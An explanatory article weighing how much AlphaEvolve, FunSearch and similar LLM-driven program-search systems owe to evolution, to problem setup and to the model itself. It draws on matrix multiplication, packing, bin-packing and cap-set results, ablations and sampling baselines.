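AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when both matrices are real, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) estimated that the method would take between 50 and 144 real multiplications and doubted that it had much practical value. In June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve was announced, Dumas and Pernet removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Their version uses only rational coefficients and works in every number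 system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. A follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), has smaller rounding errors.

Dumas and Pernet started from AlphaEvolve's solution and used algebra rather than search to convert its complex coefficients into rational ones without changing the matrix product. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications instead of the earlier 66. Their work shows that people could quickly improve on what AlphaEvolve found, but it doesn't show that they would have found a method with 48 multiplications without AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor is better evidence for search without a language model, though only for arithmetic modulo 2.

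### Packing records

Conventional software can directly tackle some of the geometry problems on which AlphaEvolve set records. One is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each circle has three unknowns, its radius and the two coordinates of its centre, which makes 78 in all. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, the distance between the centres must be at least the sum of the radii. A global optimization solver can work on the problem in this form. It splits up the range of possible values and discards parts that provably can't contain a better answer, so it can sometimes prove that its answer is the best possible, which an evolutionary search can't do.

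*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) examines how far global optimization solvers can match or surpass algorithms that language models helped to discover, and its subtitle claims "new models and improved solutions". *HeurEvo* (2026) reports that Berthold and colleagues re-solved several AlphaEvolve problems by similar means. These include packing circles into squares and rectangles, spreading points as evenly as possible, and fitting regular hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon. *HeurEvo* uses 14 versions of these problems to test a system that evolves heuristics and lets them call a solver, so the two approaches can also be combined.

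The solver paper appeared in May 2026, a year after AlphaEvolve. A solver that matches a record afterwards shows that a language model wasn't necessary for finding it. The record may still have drawn attention to the problem and given the solver's users a target. People also have to choose the equations, and the solver paper emphasizes that this choice affects how well a solver does.

In a related problem, AlphaEvolve improved on a record set by conventional mathematics. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres, one more than an earlier construction from a study of symmetric arrangements. The best proven upper limit is 868, so the true number may be far higher than 593. Davis finds the earlier work more interesting because the same study produced records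 in several dimensions at once.

### Online bin packing

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before it sees the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch evolved a function that scores the bins for each new item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

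The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the number needed. The first four rows use bins of size 150 and item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. The last three use bins of size 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling problems. The last column comes from the FunSearch-like system that Saketos and colleagues built for their Kalman filter work and first checked on this problem.

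| Sizes and number of items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch | Saketos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 120 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| Even spread, 250 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 | 4.92 |
| Even spread, 500 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| Even spread, 1,000 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 | 3.92 |
| Weibull, 5,000 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 | – |
| Weibull, 10,000 | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 | – |
| Weibull, 100,000 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 | – |

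FunSearch beat both standard rules in all ten separate runs on the Weibull problem, with an average excess of 0.44% on 10,000 items.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the evolved functions do. The function for evenly spread item sizes is a chain of eleven conditions. It puts each item in a bin where the remaining gap would be at most 7, preferring tighter fits. If there is no such bin, it uses the first one where the gap would be more than 21, so it never leaves a gap between those two values.

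This works because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap smaller than 20 can never be filled. Suppose a bin has 60 units left and an item of size 45 arrives. Best fit may put it there and waste 15 units. FunSearch's rule puts it in a bin with more room and leaves the 60 units free for an item of size 53 to 60, which is about one arrival in ten. This helps only if many items are still to come. Herrmann and Pallez found that the rule uses 2% fewer bins than best fit on average with 500 items, but does worse with fewer than 90.

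The function for the Weibull problem is much harder to read. It adds up ratios of powers of the item size and the free space, then subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could explain it only by running it and watching its decisions. Roughly, it puts the item in a bin that it fits perfectly, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the emptiest bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. If there is no such bin, it opens a new one.

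Both functions exploit a known distribution of sizes and are much less useful on others. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five heuristics from language-model searches with five hand-written ones on 6,064 problems from twelve collections. Best fit came first overall and in ten of the collections. FunSearch's function for evenly spread sizes came second overall. Its Weibull function came last in every collection, including one with a different Weibull distribution. On average, it used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit.

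Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved functions' constants with a standard tuning program, using 5,000 evaluations, but this changed the overall results by at most 2.5%. On fresh problems from FunSearch's uniform distribution, tuning made the chain of conditions worse. With 1,000 items, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above best fit's. The tuner therefore did not match the constants FunSearch had found for that function.

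A better-chosen formula makes the tuning easy. Herrmann and Pallez reduced the strategy to two numbers, *a* and *b*. Their rule puts an item into the tightest bin where it leaves a gap of at most *a*. If there is no such bin, the item goes into one where it leaves at least *b*, or else into a new bin. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on evenly spread sizes. A version with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 beat FunSearch's Weibull function by 0.12%. Once someone has written down the right two-number rule, brute force is enough to tune it, since there are only 1,071 combinations with *a* from 0 to 20 and *b* from 0 to 50. All of Herrmann and Pallez's experiments, including the tuning, ran within minutes on a laptop.

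The two-number rule also needs new values for each distribution, and it too does badly when there are few items, but a person can see how to adapt it. The rule's success also makes FunSearch's margin over best fit less impressive. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on these particular distributions, so FunSearch was compared with general-purpose rules that ignore the expected item sizes, not with anyone's best attempt at the same problem.

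None of this shows that random edits would have found the strategy. Researchers had used genetic programming to design packing rules before language models, but FunSearch's random editor had no comparisons, so it could not build a chain of conditions. The FunSearch paper reports results for that editor only on *I*(15,10). Herrmann and Pallez found their simpler rule by analyzing FunSearch's functions, and they concede that already knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped.

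## What remains when evolution is removed and the model is only sampled?

Independent sampling tests what evolution adds by keeping the language model and removing the evolution. The model writes many programs from the same prompt without building on earlier ones, an evaluator scores them, and the user keeps the best. If this does as well as FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, the model and the way the problem was set up account for most of the performance, and evolution adds little. The search would still be more than brute force, because a good model's samples are very different from random programs.

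### The developers' own ablations

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives results for several reduced versions of FunSearch on *I*(15,10), with five runs each:

| Version | What each prompt contains | Runs that built a full-size set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | two earlier programs, from one of several islands | 2 |
| One parent | one earlier program | 1 |
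| One island | two earlier programs, all from one population | 0 |
| No evolution | only the user's starting function | 0 |

Success counts from five runs are weak evidence here, as they were in the comparison of Codey with StarCoder, and the average scores are better evidence. Removing evolution and removing the skeleton were the two most damaging changes, whereas a single island still produced large sets. The version with one parent program also did worse than the full system on cap sets in eight dimensions.

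Without evolution, FunSearch's sparse prompt gave the model very little information about the task. Evolution provides that information by gradually filling the prompt with functions that work.

Novikov and colleagues ran similar ablations on AlphaEvolve, whose prompts are much richer. For the search for matrix multiplication methods, they tried five reduced versions:

- **No evolution:** every prompt contains the same initial program.
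- **No context:** the prompt leaves out the problem-specific information.
- **Small model only:** one small model replaces the mix of a small and a large one.
- **No full-file evolution:** the model can change only the loss function, which measures how far a candidate is from a correct method.
- **No meta-prompt evolution:** the model no longer suggests instructions for its own prompts.

Novikov and colleagues tested only the first two on kissing numbers. Every reduced version did worse than the full system at the same computing budget, averaged over three runs. The results appear only as curves of a combined score, so it is hard to tell how many multiplications each part saved or how many spheres it added. Using only a small model worsened the results, whereas FunSearch, according to Novikov and colleagues, gained nothing from larger models.

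AlphaEvolve reached one of its matrix multiplication programs after 15 mutations. The program differs from the initial one in its optimizer, starting values, loss function and range of settings. With independent sampling, the model would have to write all of these changes, or something equally good, in a single answer.

*CodeEvolve* reports the same kind of test with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on packing circles into a square. Its "no evolution" version sends the model the initial prompt and program every time, while "naive evolution" runs a standard evolutionary search without the system's special operators. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, naive evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. Showing the model several different solutions also helped. Runs whose prompts included two or three other solutions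 and no ancestors of the current program beat AlphaEvolve's result, but runs whose prompts included only ancestors did not.

These results all favour evolution, but each comes from developers testing their own system. They also ran the no-evolution versions with a prompt written for evolution, showing the model a weak program and asking for a better one. Someone who wanted sampling to succeed would probably describe the task and ask for a complete solution.

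### Sampling on a $20 budget

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) removed evolution and only sampled the model. AlphaEvolve is closed, so they compared two simple methods with the open system ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

The first method is independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, begins with 20 independent programs. To generate each program in the next round, it picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round and adds them and their scores to the prompt. It starts over after ten rounds. Because scores don't affect which programs are picked, the method builds on earlier programs without selecting the better ones.

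Each method had a budget of $20 for model calls per problem, and each program could run for up to five minutes. ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 programs within this budget, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper models from the same family. All three methods received the same problem descriptions, which contained no expert hints.

In the table, an arrow shows whether higher or lower is better. "Size" is how many numbers a program must output to specify a solution. For the autocorrelation and overlap problems, a solution is a step function with any number of steps. For the Heilbronn problem, it is a set of 11 points in a triangle, placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

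| Problem | Size | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | any | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | any | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 3 | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | any | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
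| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | any | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points ↓ | 32 | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points ↑ | 22 | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 11 per sphere | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 78 | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

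In Gideoni and colleagues' results, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. This is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra components helped little at this budget, but it doesn't show that sampling is better.

The sizes of the problems help to explain the pattern. Sequential sampling equalled or beat AlphaEvolve on the four problems whose solutions have at most 78 numbers. On the other five, neither sampling method reached even the pre-AlphaEvolve record. A single program can attack a problem with 22 or 78 unknowns by running a standard numerical optimizer from many starting points for five minutes. If the model writes such a program in one attempt, evolution has little left to improve. ShinkaEvolve did hardly better on the five larger problems, beating the earlier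 record on only one. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about problems that are easy for a modern model, and it gives little indication of what evolution could do on the others with more money.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. In a separate circle-packing test with a plain prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best result in one of three runs, so a second set of runs could easily change several rows of the table.

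For the baselines, they could estimate the role of luck by generating extra programs, up to 2,000 per problem for independent sampling. If *c* of *n* programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a random batch of *k* contains at least one of them is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. With a single success among 2,000 programs, a batch of 500 would contain it a quarter of the time. On average over the nine problems, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20, although the uncertainty was large. These estimates still treat ShinkaEvolve's one run as its true level.

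ShinkaEvolve may also be a weak representative of evolution. *CodeEvolve* compared three open systems with the same model and budget, and ShinkaEvolve had the worst average on eight of nine problems. CodeEvolve overtook AlphaEvolve on the 26 circles for about $6 and eventually reached 2.63598. That is slightly better than either sampling method, though CodeEvolve used its own prompt. However, Gideoni and colleagues had adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it wasn't competitive with the defaults. They also tried OpenEvolve with different models, and it never beat ShinkaEvolve on the six problems where it ran.

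The simple methods remained competitive on other kinds of task. On ten hard optimization problems from a benchmark called ALE-Bench, where each method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve works strictly in sequence, so with only 50 programs it can use many of them on one poor approach. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests, on six, while independent sampling beat it on only two. First attempts in these competitions almost always crashed, so both baselines also had to let the model debug its programs.

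All these budgets are small, but Gideoni and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger ones. They point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues on proving open mathematical statements, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each.

### The kissing number

The largest gap in the table is on the kissing number, where both baselines arranged 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve arranged 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the value of evolution. ShinkaEvolve, which also evolves programs, found only 402.

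Mathematicians have long known an 11-dimensional lattice, a regularly repeating arrangement, in which each sphere touches 438 others. Both baselines may have rebuilt it. Gideoni and colleagues say that models often write down the vectors directly and, at least in their first answer, don't extend known constructions. They therefore expected a sequential method to do better on this problem, but it did no better than independent sampling.

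AlphaEvolve also accumulates progress in a way that neither baseline does, because it often gives each new program the best construction so far. Novikov and colleagues found that the final result often came from a chain of specialized programs, in which early programs made large gains from a simple start and later ones fine-tuned a nearly finished construction. Sequential sampling passes on programs and their scores but not their constructions, so every program has to place all its spheres within its own five minutes.

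One could give independent sampling the same advantage by letting each program improve the best arrangement so far while the prompt stays fixed. If that reached 593, the result would be due to the stored arrangement rather than the evolution of programs. AlphaEvolve's ablation is the best available evidence that evolution matters here, since it compares versions with equal compute, but it is based on three runs.

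### Does it matter which programs the model sees?

Sequential sampling works fairly well with parents chosen at random. Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, seem to have found the opposite. Their system stores short descriptions of changes instead of whole programs, but before building it they tested what ordinary evolution gets from the evaluator. They used OpenEvolve to imitate AlphaEvolve and changed one thing at a time. One version hid all scores from the model but still showed it the best programs. Another showed the scores but picked the programs at random from the search's history. Higher is better throughout:

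| Task | Standard | Scores hidden | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing unknown functions | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Packing 11 hexagons | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving linear systems | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Fast convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

Hiding the scores had little effect. In symbolic regression, where the score is minus the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, hiding them made the error about 1.2 times as large, while using random programs made it almost five times as large. The model apparently learns much more from the good programs themselves than from their scores. That fits FunSearch, whose prompts contain two programs in order of quality but no scores.

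The two experiments differ in more than the choice of parents:

| | Sequential sampling | DeltaEvolve's random version |
|---|---|---|
| Where parents come from | the previous round, if they ran | the whole history of the search |
| Starting point | the task description | a weak working program |
| How a new program arises | the model writes it in full | the model edits a parent |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini and o3-mini |

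DeltaEvolve's starting programs are deliberately poor. The one for unknown functions guesses at random, and the one for hexagons uses a fixed grid inside an outer hexagon more than twice as wide as necessary. A random draw from the history can pick one of these programs even late in a run, and the edited version inherits most of its faults. Sequential sampling can't go back further than one round, and its first round already consists of complete attempts by a strong model. Requiring that parents ran successfully is also a mild form of selection.

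The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because random parents didn't help Gideoni and colleagues much either. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. Most of sequential sampling's success seems to come from what Gemini 2.5 Pro can write unaided. One could test this explanation by letting sequential sampling favour high-scoring parents and keeping everything else the same.

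Jiang and colleagues also tested independent sampling, and it did much worse than evolution on all five tasks. There are reasons to doubt this result. On hexagons, sampling scored 0.4913, exactly the score the packing formula would give the starting grid, so it apparently never produced a better valid arrangement. It also used only about 20% to 60% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as evolution did with the same models. The token counts are also identical for two different families of models, so it is doubtful that the second set of figures is an independent test.

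Repeatedly editing only the best program so far did much better than sampling on three of the five tasks. With the GPT-5-mini pair, it closed between 75% and 83% of the gap between sampling and full evolution on those three. On the other two tasks it did no better than sampling, perhaps because the edits never moved away from the first idea.

### When building on old programs should pay

*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies this choice mathematically. A search has a fixed budget that it can divide among generating fresh solutions, mutating old ones and recombining several, and each operation uses its own amount of that budget.

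In their simplest case, the score of a fresh solution follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutating a solution with score *x* gives a new score of

*μx* + *σZ*,

where *Z* is a random draw from the same bell curve. The number *μ* is the share of the parent's advantage that the child keeps, and *σ* is how widely the results of mutation vary.

Suppose the best score so far is a positive number *u*. A fresh solution beats it if *Z* > *u*. A mutation of the best solution beats it if *μu* + *σZ* > *u*, which means *Z* > *u*(1 − *μ*)/*σ*. The mutation is therefore more likely to beat it when 1 − *μ* is less than *σ*. Building on old programs helps if an edit keeps most of what made the parent good and still varies enough to improve on it.

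Mutating the best solution can require far fewer tries than fresh sampling. With a large budget of *n* tries, the best fresh solution scores about √(2 ln *n*). If *μ* = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.2, mutating the best solution reaches about twice that score. Fresh sampling would need about *n*⁴ tries to match it, or a trillion tries instead of a thousand. If *μ* = 0.7 and *σ* = 0.2, each edit loses too much and fresh sampling is better. If *μ* is 1 or more, the best score grows at least in proportion to the budget. This growth can't last long on a problem with a maximum score, and mutation gains nothing if fresh samples can already reach that maximum.

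The same formula applies when parents are chosen at random. With *μ* = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.2, repeated mutation without selection produces scores whose standard deviation settles at *σ*/√(1 − *μ*²), or about 0.46. That is less than half the spread of fresh solutions, so the best of many would be worse than under independent sampling. With selection, the same edits have a large advantage over independent sampling. DeltaEvolve's collapse looks like the case without selection. Random parents can still work if the model's revisions are better than their parents on average, which is more plausible for a strong model that is given the scores to beat.

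Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a problem that needs all three operations. Fresh solutions supply two starting points, one of them rare. Recombination finds the midpoint between two solutions, and the search can reach the right horizontal position only by repeating this step many times. Only mutation can then move the solution upwards. A search that uses too little of any of the three operations is unlikely to reach 90% of the best achievable score. This proves that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

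Another of their results concerns diversity. The task is to find a hidden string of *n* bits, and each fresh candidate is a random equation that the string satisfies. Recombination adds two equations. A search that can store only *w* candidates needs on the order of *w* + 2ⁿ⁻ʷ operations. For a 30-bit string, that is a few dozen operations with room for 30 candidates, about a thousand with room for 20 and about a million with room for 10. Only the hidden string earns any score, so the early candidates look worthless, but a search that discards them has to rely on guessing. This is a reason to keep a varied population, as FunSearch does with its islands, although the theory uses idealized operations and includes no experiments with language models.

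### How much information selection can add

Independent sampling also gives a rough measure of the model's prior. If the best of *N* samples reaches a given score, the model probably writes a program that good at least about once in *N* tries. For the problem with 16 points, *N* was at most 2,000, so choosing the best program supplied at most log₂ 2,000, or about 11, bits of information. A ten-line function contains about 2,400 bits. Many programs would have worked, so the search didn't have to find all of those bits, but the evaluator's choice clearly accounts for only a small part of the finished program. The rest came from the model, the prompt and the way people had set up the problem. Gideoni and colleagues give the most weight to the problem setup, and found that widening the search space improved results more than changing the search method.

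Evolution can draw far more information from the evaluator than independent sampling can, because it selects repeatedly. Choosing one parent from 1,000 stored programs passes on up to 10 bits, so 15 such choices in a row can pass on up to 150. Independent sampling would need 2¹⁵⁰ tries, or about 10⁴⁵, to match that. These are upper limits, and a search that keeps choosing between near-copies of the same program gets much less. But they explain why sampling can match evolution on a small packing problem and fall far behind when a solution needs many improvements in sequence.

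Neither count includes the search inside a program, such as a five-minute run of a numerical optimizer. Some of the apparent one-shot skill in the nine problems is therefore ordinary trial and error with selection, carried out by code the model wrote.

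## Does the model supply human insight or only well-formed code?

What the model contributes to a good program could be real ideas about the problem, or it could be little more than fluent Python.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the model in their system makes little use of context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". In their view, its suggestions improve only marginally on earlier programs, and the skeleton and the evolutionary search turn these small gains into discoveries. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) likewise write that their similar system relies on the model's "pre-trained pattern matching and sequence completion capability".

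Davis gives the model no credit for mathematics, but Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) hold in *Evolution through Large Models* that a model trained on changes to code can "approximate likely changes that humans would make", so its edits carry over some of what programmers know.

### Edits that people would make

Lehman and colleagues used a diff model, which learns from programmers' changes to files on GitHub and the short messages describing them. Given a file and a message, it writes a plausible change. Ordinary genetic programming also draws on human knowledge. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that the designers of these systems usually allow edits that add whole blocks, such as an if/else statement, because changing single characters would leave far too many possibilities. A diff model learns its edits from many programmers instead of relying on one designer.

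To compare random edits with a language model's edits, Lehman and colleagues used a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by 2. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming each of the four variables in turn and then changing the 2 to a 3. Each proposer had to fix all the bugs in a single edit. The success rate of random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 tries fixed all five. A diff model with 300 million parameters could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of error.

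This test requires several changes at once, which is where a better proposer has its largest advantage. A programmer who notices one misnamed variable will correct the other three as well, and the model has learned to do the same. But the test suits the model unusually well, because the repaired function resembles code that appeared many times in its training data, whereas no repository contained a record-setting ranking function for cap sets.

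The main experiment of Lehman and colleagues is harder to explain by familiarity. In Sodarace, a program describes a two-dimensional robot made of masses and springs, and its score is the distance the robot travels in a simulation. The model had seen no Sodarace programs in training. Each run began with a simple hand-written program and tried about a million edits. The search kept the best robot for each of 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass, and runs from nearly every starting program found a robot for every combination. The model received very little information about the goal, since the edit requests were messages such as "Small change to make_walker function".

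The diff model did better when programs built robots by calling methods such as `add_muscle` than when they filled in a Python dictionary directly. Lehman and colleagues attributed this to the first style being closer to the Python in the training data. Much of the model's contribution here was therefore probably general skill with code, and that skill was limited. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), a 6-billion-parameter model combined earlier Sodarace programs into new ones, and only about 30% of these described a valid robot.

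### What the prompt reveals about the problem

Davis argues that FunSearch gives its model no chance to use mathematics. The prompt contains two priority functions and a request for another, but doesn't explain what the functions are for. He imagines replacing the model with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability that could solve the cap set problem if asked. This AI would have no opportunity to use that ability, and Davis sees no reason to think that FunSearch would work with it at all. He concludes that FunSearch's success indicates nothing about the model's knowledge of mathematics. At most, it reflects how the model's idiosyncratic measure of similarity happens to arrange good and bad priority functions.

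His premise isn't quite right even for FunSearch. FunSearch builds each prompt from the skeleton and removes the other functions, but it keeps the opening line, "Finds large cap sets." The starting function also has a comment that it returns the priority for adding a vector to the cap set. A superhuman mathematician could surely guess the rest of the problem. For admissible sets, the prompt gives the name but not the definition, and the term is much more obscure. To test whether Codey used these names at all, one could replace them with meaningless words and check whether the search slows down.

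Davis's premise is false for AlphaEvolve, because its prompts describe the problem. The model can use whatever mathematics it has learned, and Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they left out the problem-specific information. So Davis's argument doesn't rule out that this model understands mathematics, though these results don't prove that it does.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, for which Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, includes a small experiment that shows how much a hint in the prompt can matter. The task was to find small Nikodym sets, which are collections of points in a *q* × *q* grid with a special arithmetic. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about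 *q*^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of *q* log *q*, which is far fewer when *q* is large. After the researchers added to the prompt that the better size was possible, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^1.5 points, and it eventually matched the known size.

The hint contains a target but no method, and a random editor couldn't use it. It may have led the model to recall the published construction, or to abandon an approach that could never reach the target. In either case, the model's proposals depended on knowledge of the problem.

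### The symmetry in the admissible sets

The best-documented case of something like insight in FunSearch is a symmetry in admissible sets. Before researchers restricted the search to symmetric sets, three of five runs on *I*(12,7) built a full-size set of 792 vectors, and all three sets were symmetric. Their twelve positions fell into four groups of three, and rotating the entries within any group left the set as a whole unchanged.

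Symmetric sets are rare. Swapping the 1s and 2s in any one position turns a full-size set into another full-size set, so each set belongs to a family of 2¹² = 4,096. If one member is symmetric, another has the same symmetry only if, in each group of three positions, the swap applies to all three or to none. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 members, or 0.4%. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, less than 1% of full-size sets are symmetric overall. If the three successful runs had picked full-size sets at random, the chance that all three were symmetric would have been less than one in a million.

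The researchers found the symmetry by reading the code. The evolved function loops through the twelve positions, adding or subtracting a term at each. It uses the position number *i* only to compute its remainder after division by 4 and to look up entries four places apart. In Python, negative positions count from the end of a list, so four places before position 0 is position 8. Each step therefore compares entries within one of the groups {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Rotating the entries of a group only changes the order in which the function adds the same terms, so the priority stays the same.

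To make the pattern easier to see, the team evolved the function further with a score that also subtracted a millionth of a point for every rejected vector that had outranked an accepted one. This favors functions that describe the set more exactly. The new function was longer but showed the grouping more clearly. The team then verified that the set itself was symmetric. A symmetric ranking doesn't guarantee this, because the skeleton might accept one rotated version of a vector and reject another.

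They guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the skeleton so that it could build nothing else. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the cap set capacity, which is the number *C* for which the largest cap sets grow roughly like *C*ⁿ:

| Admissible set | Vectors | Lower bound on *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Best result before FunSearch | – | 2.2180 |
| *I*(12,7), no symmetry required | 792 | 2.2184 |
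| *I*(15,10), symmetric | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
| Length 21, weight 15, symmetric but not full-size | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| Length 24, weight 17, symmetric but not full-size | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

The best proven upper bound is 2.756, so even the last result is far from settling the problem. About four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the code and changed the skeleton. Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project, but gives "99.99% of the credit" to Jordan Ellenberg, the team's cap set expert. Recognizing the symmetry was certainly a human achievement, but it doesn't explain why the programs were symmetric.

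### Why the programs were symmetric

One explanation is that the model writes code the way people do. A programmer who has to score a list usually writes a loop that applies the same rule to every entry. If the rule also compares each entry with an earlier one, and Python wraps around to the end of the list when the index goes past the start, the result has a rotational symmetry even if nobody thought of it. The function for *I*(12,7) has this form. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise suggest that models trained on human code tend to write code with similar traits. The model would then have inherited a programming habit from people rather than an insight into admissible sets.

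Another explanation is that the search favours short programs, and a symmetric set takes less information to specify. FunSearch favours shorter programs among those with equal scores, but only weakly. The formula as printed would favour longer programs, apparently because of a sign error. If it was meant to divide each program's length by that of the longest in the group, the shortest program is at most 2.7 times as likely to enter a prompt as the longest, whereas one extra vector in the score can make a 22,000-fold difference. The explicit preference for short code therefore probably had little effect.

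The model may have its own preference for short code. Davis finds this plausible but notes that nobody has examined the code it learned from. He objects more strongly to the team's suggestion that FunSearch loosely seeks low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning objects that a very short program can produce. He estimates that about 40 lines of Matlab could find the largest cap set in any dimension by checking every possibility. That program would not be much longer than FunSearch's own programs with their skeleton, and its answer would be exact, but it would take impossibly long to run. A search for the shortest description would still lead to this program. The objection is much weaker if running time counts as well as length, as it does in Levin's universal search.

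The skeleton may matter more than either preference. It accepts vectors in order of priority, so the function has to put hundreds of vectors in a workable order. In a symmetric *I*(12,7), the 792 vectors form only 40 families of rotated versions. A symmetric ranking gives every member of a family the same priority, so it only has to order 40 families instead of 792 separate vectors. Selection would favour such rankings regardless of what proposed them.

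The skeleton can explain why symmetric rankings survived, but not why they appeared. They appear only if something writes loops that treat positions alike, which the model tends to do. The earlier experiment with random edits can't separate the skeleton's effect from the model's, because it used *I*(15,10) with the symmetry built in, and the random editor had no loops. A better test would add loops to the random editor and run it on *I*(12,7). If its full-size sets were symmetric too, we wouldn't need human coding habits to explain the result.

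### The cap set of 512 vectors

FunSearch's other well-known result is a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. The previous record, 496, came from a complicated combination of cap sets in lower dimensions. FunSearch built its set from scratch, but reached 512 in only 4 of 140 runs.

Because the skeleton picks vectors in order of priority, the finished list had a visible structure. The first 128 vectors contained no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. The team went back to the function to find out which vectors without zeros belonged to the set. With positions numbered from 0 to 7, the priority depends heavily on whether positions 1 and 7 hold the same entry, and likewise positions 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. The team called each such match a reflection. Of the 256 vectors without zeros, the set contains exactly the 128 that have at least two reflections.

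By adding some conditions for the remaining vectors, the team could write a program that lists all 512 directly, without ranking or greedy search. This simplified version resembles the Hill cap, a 112-vector cap set that Raymond Hill described in 1973 and that is the largest possible in six dimensions. The Hill cap also contains half of the vectors without zeros, chosen by their reflections. Its other 80 vectors each have three nonzero entries.

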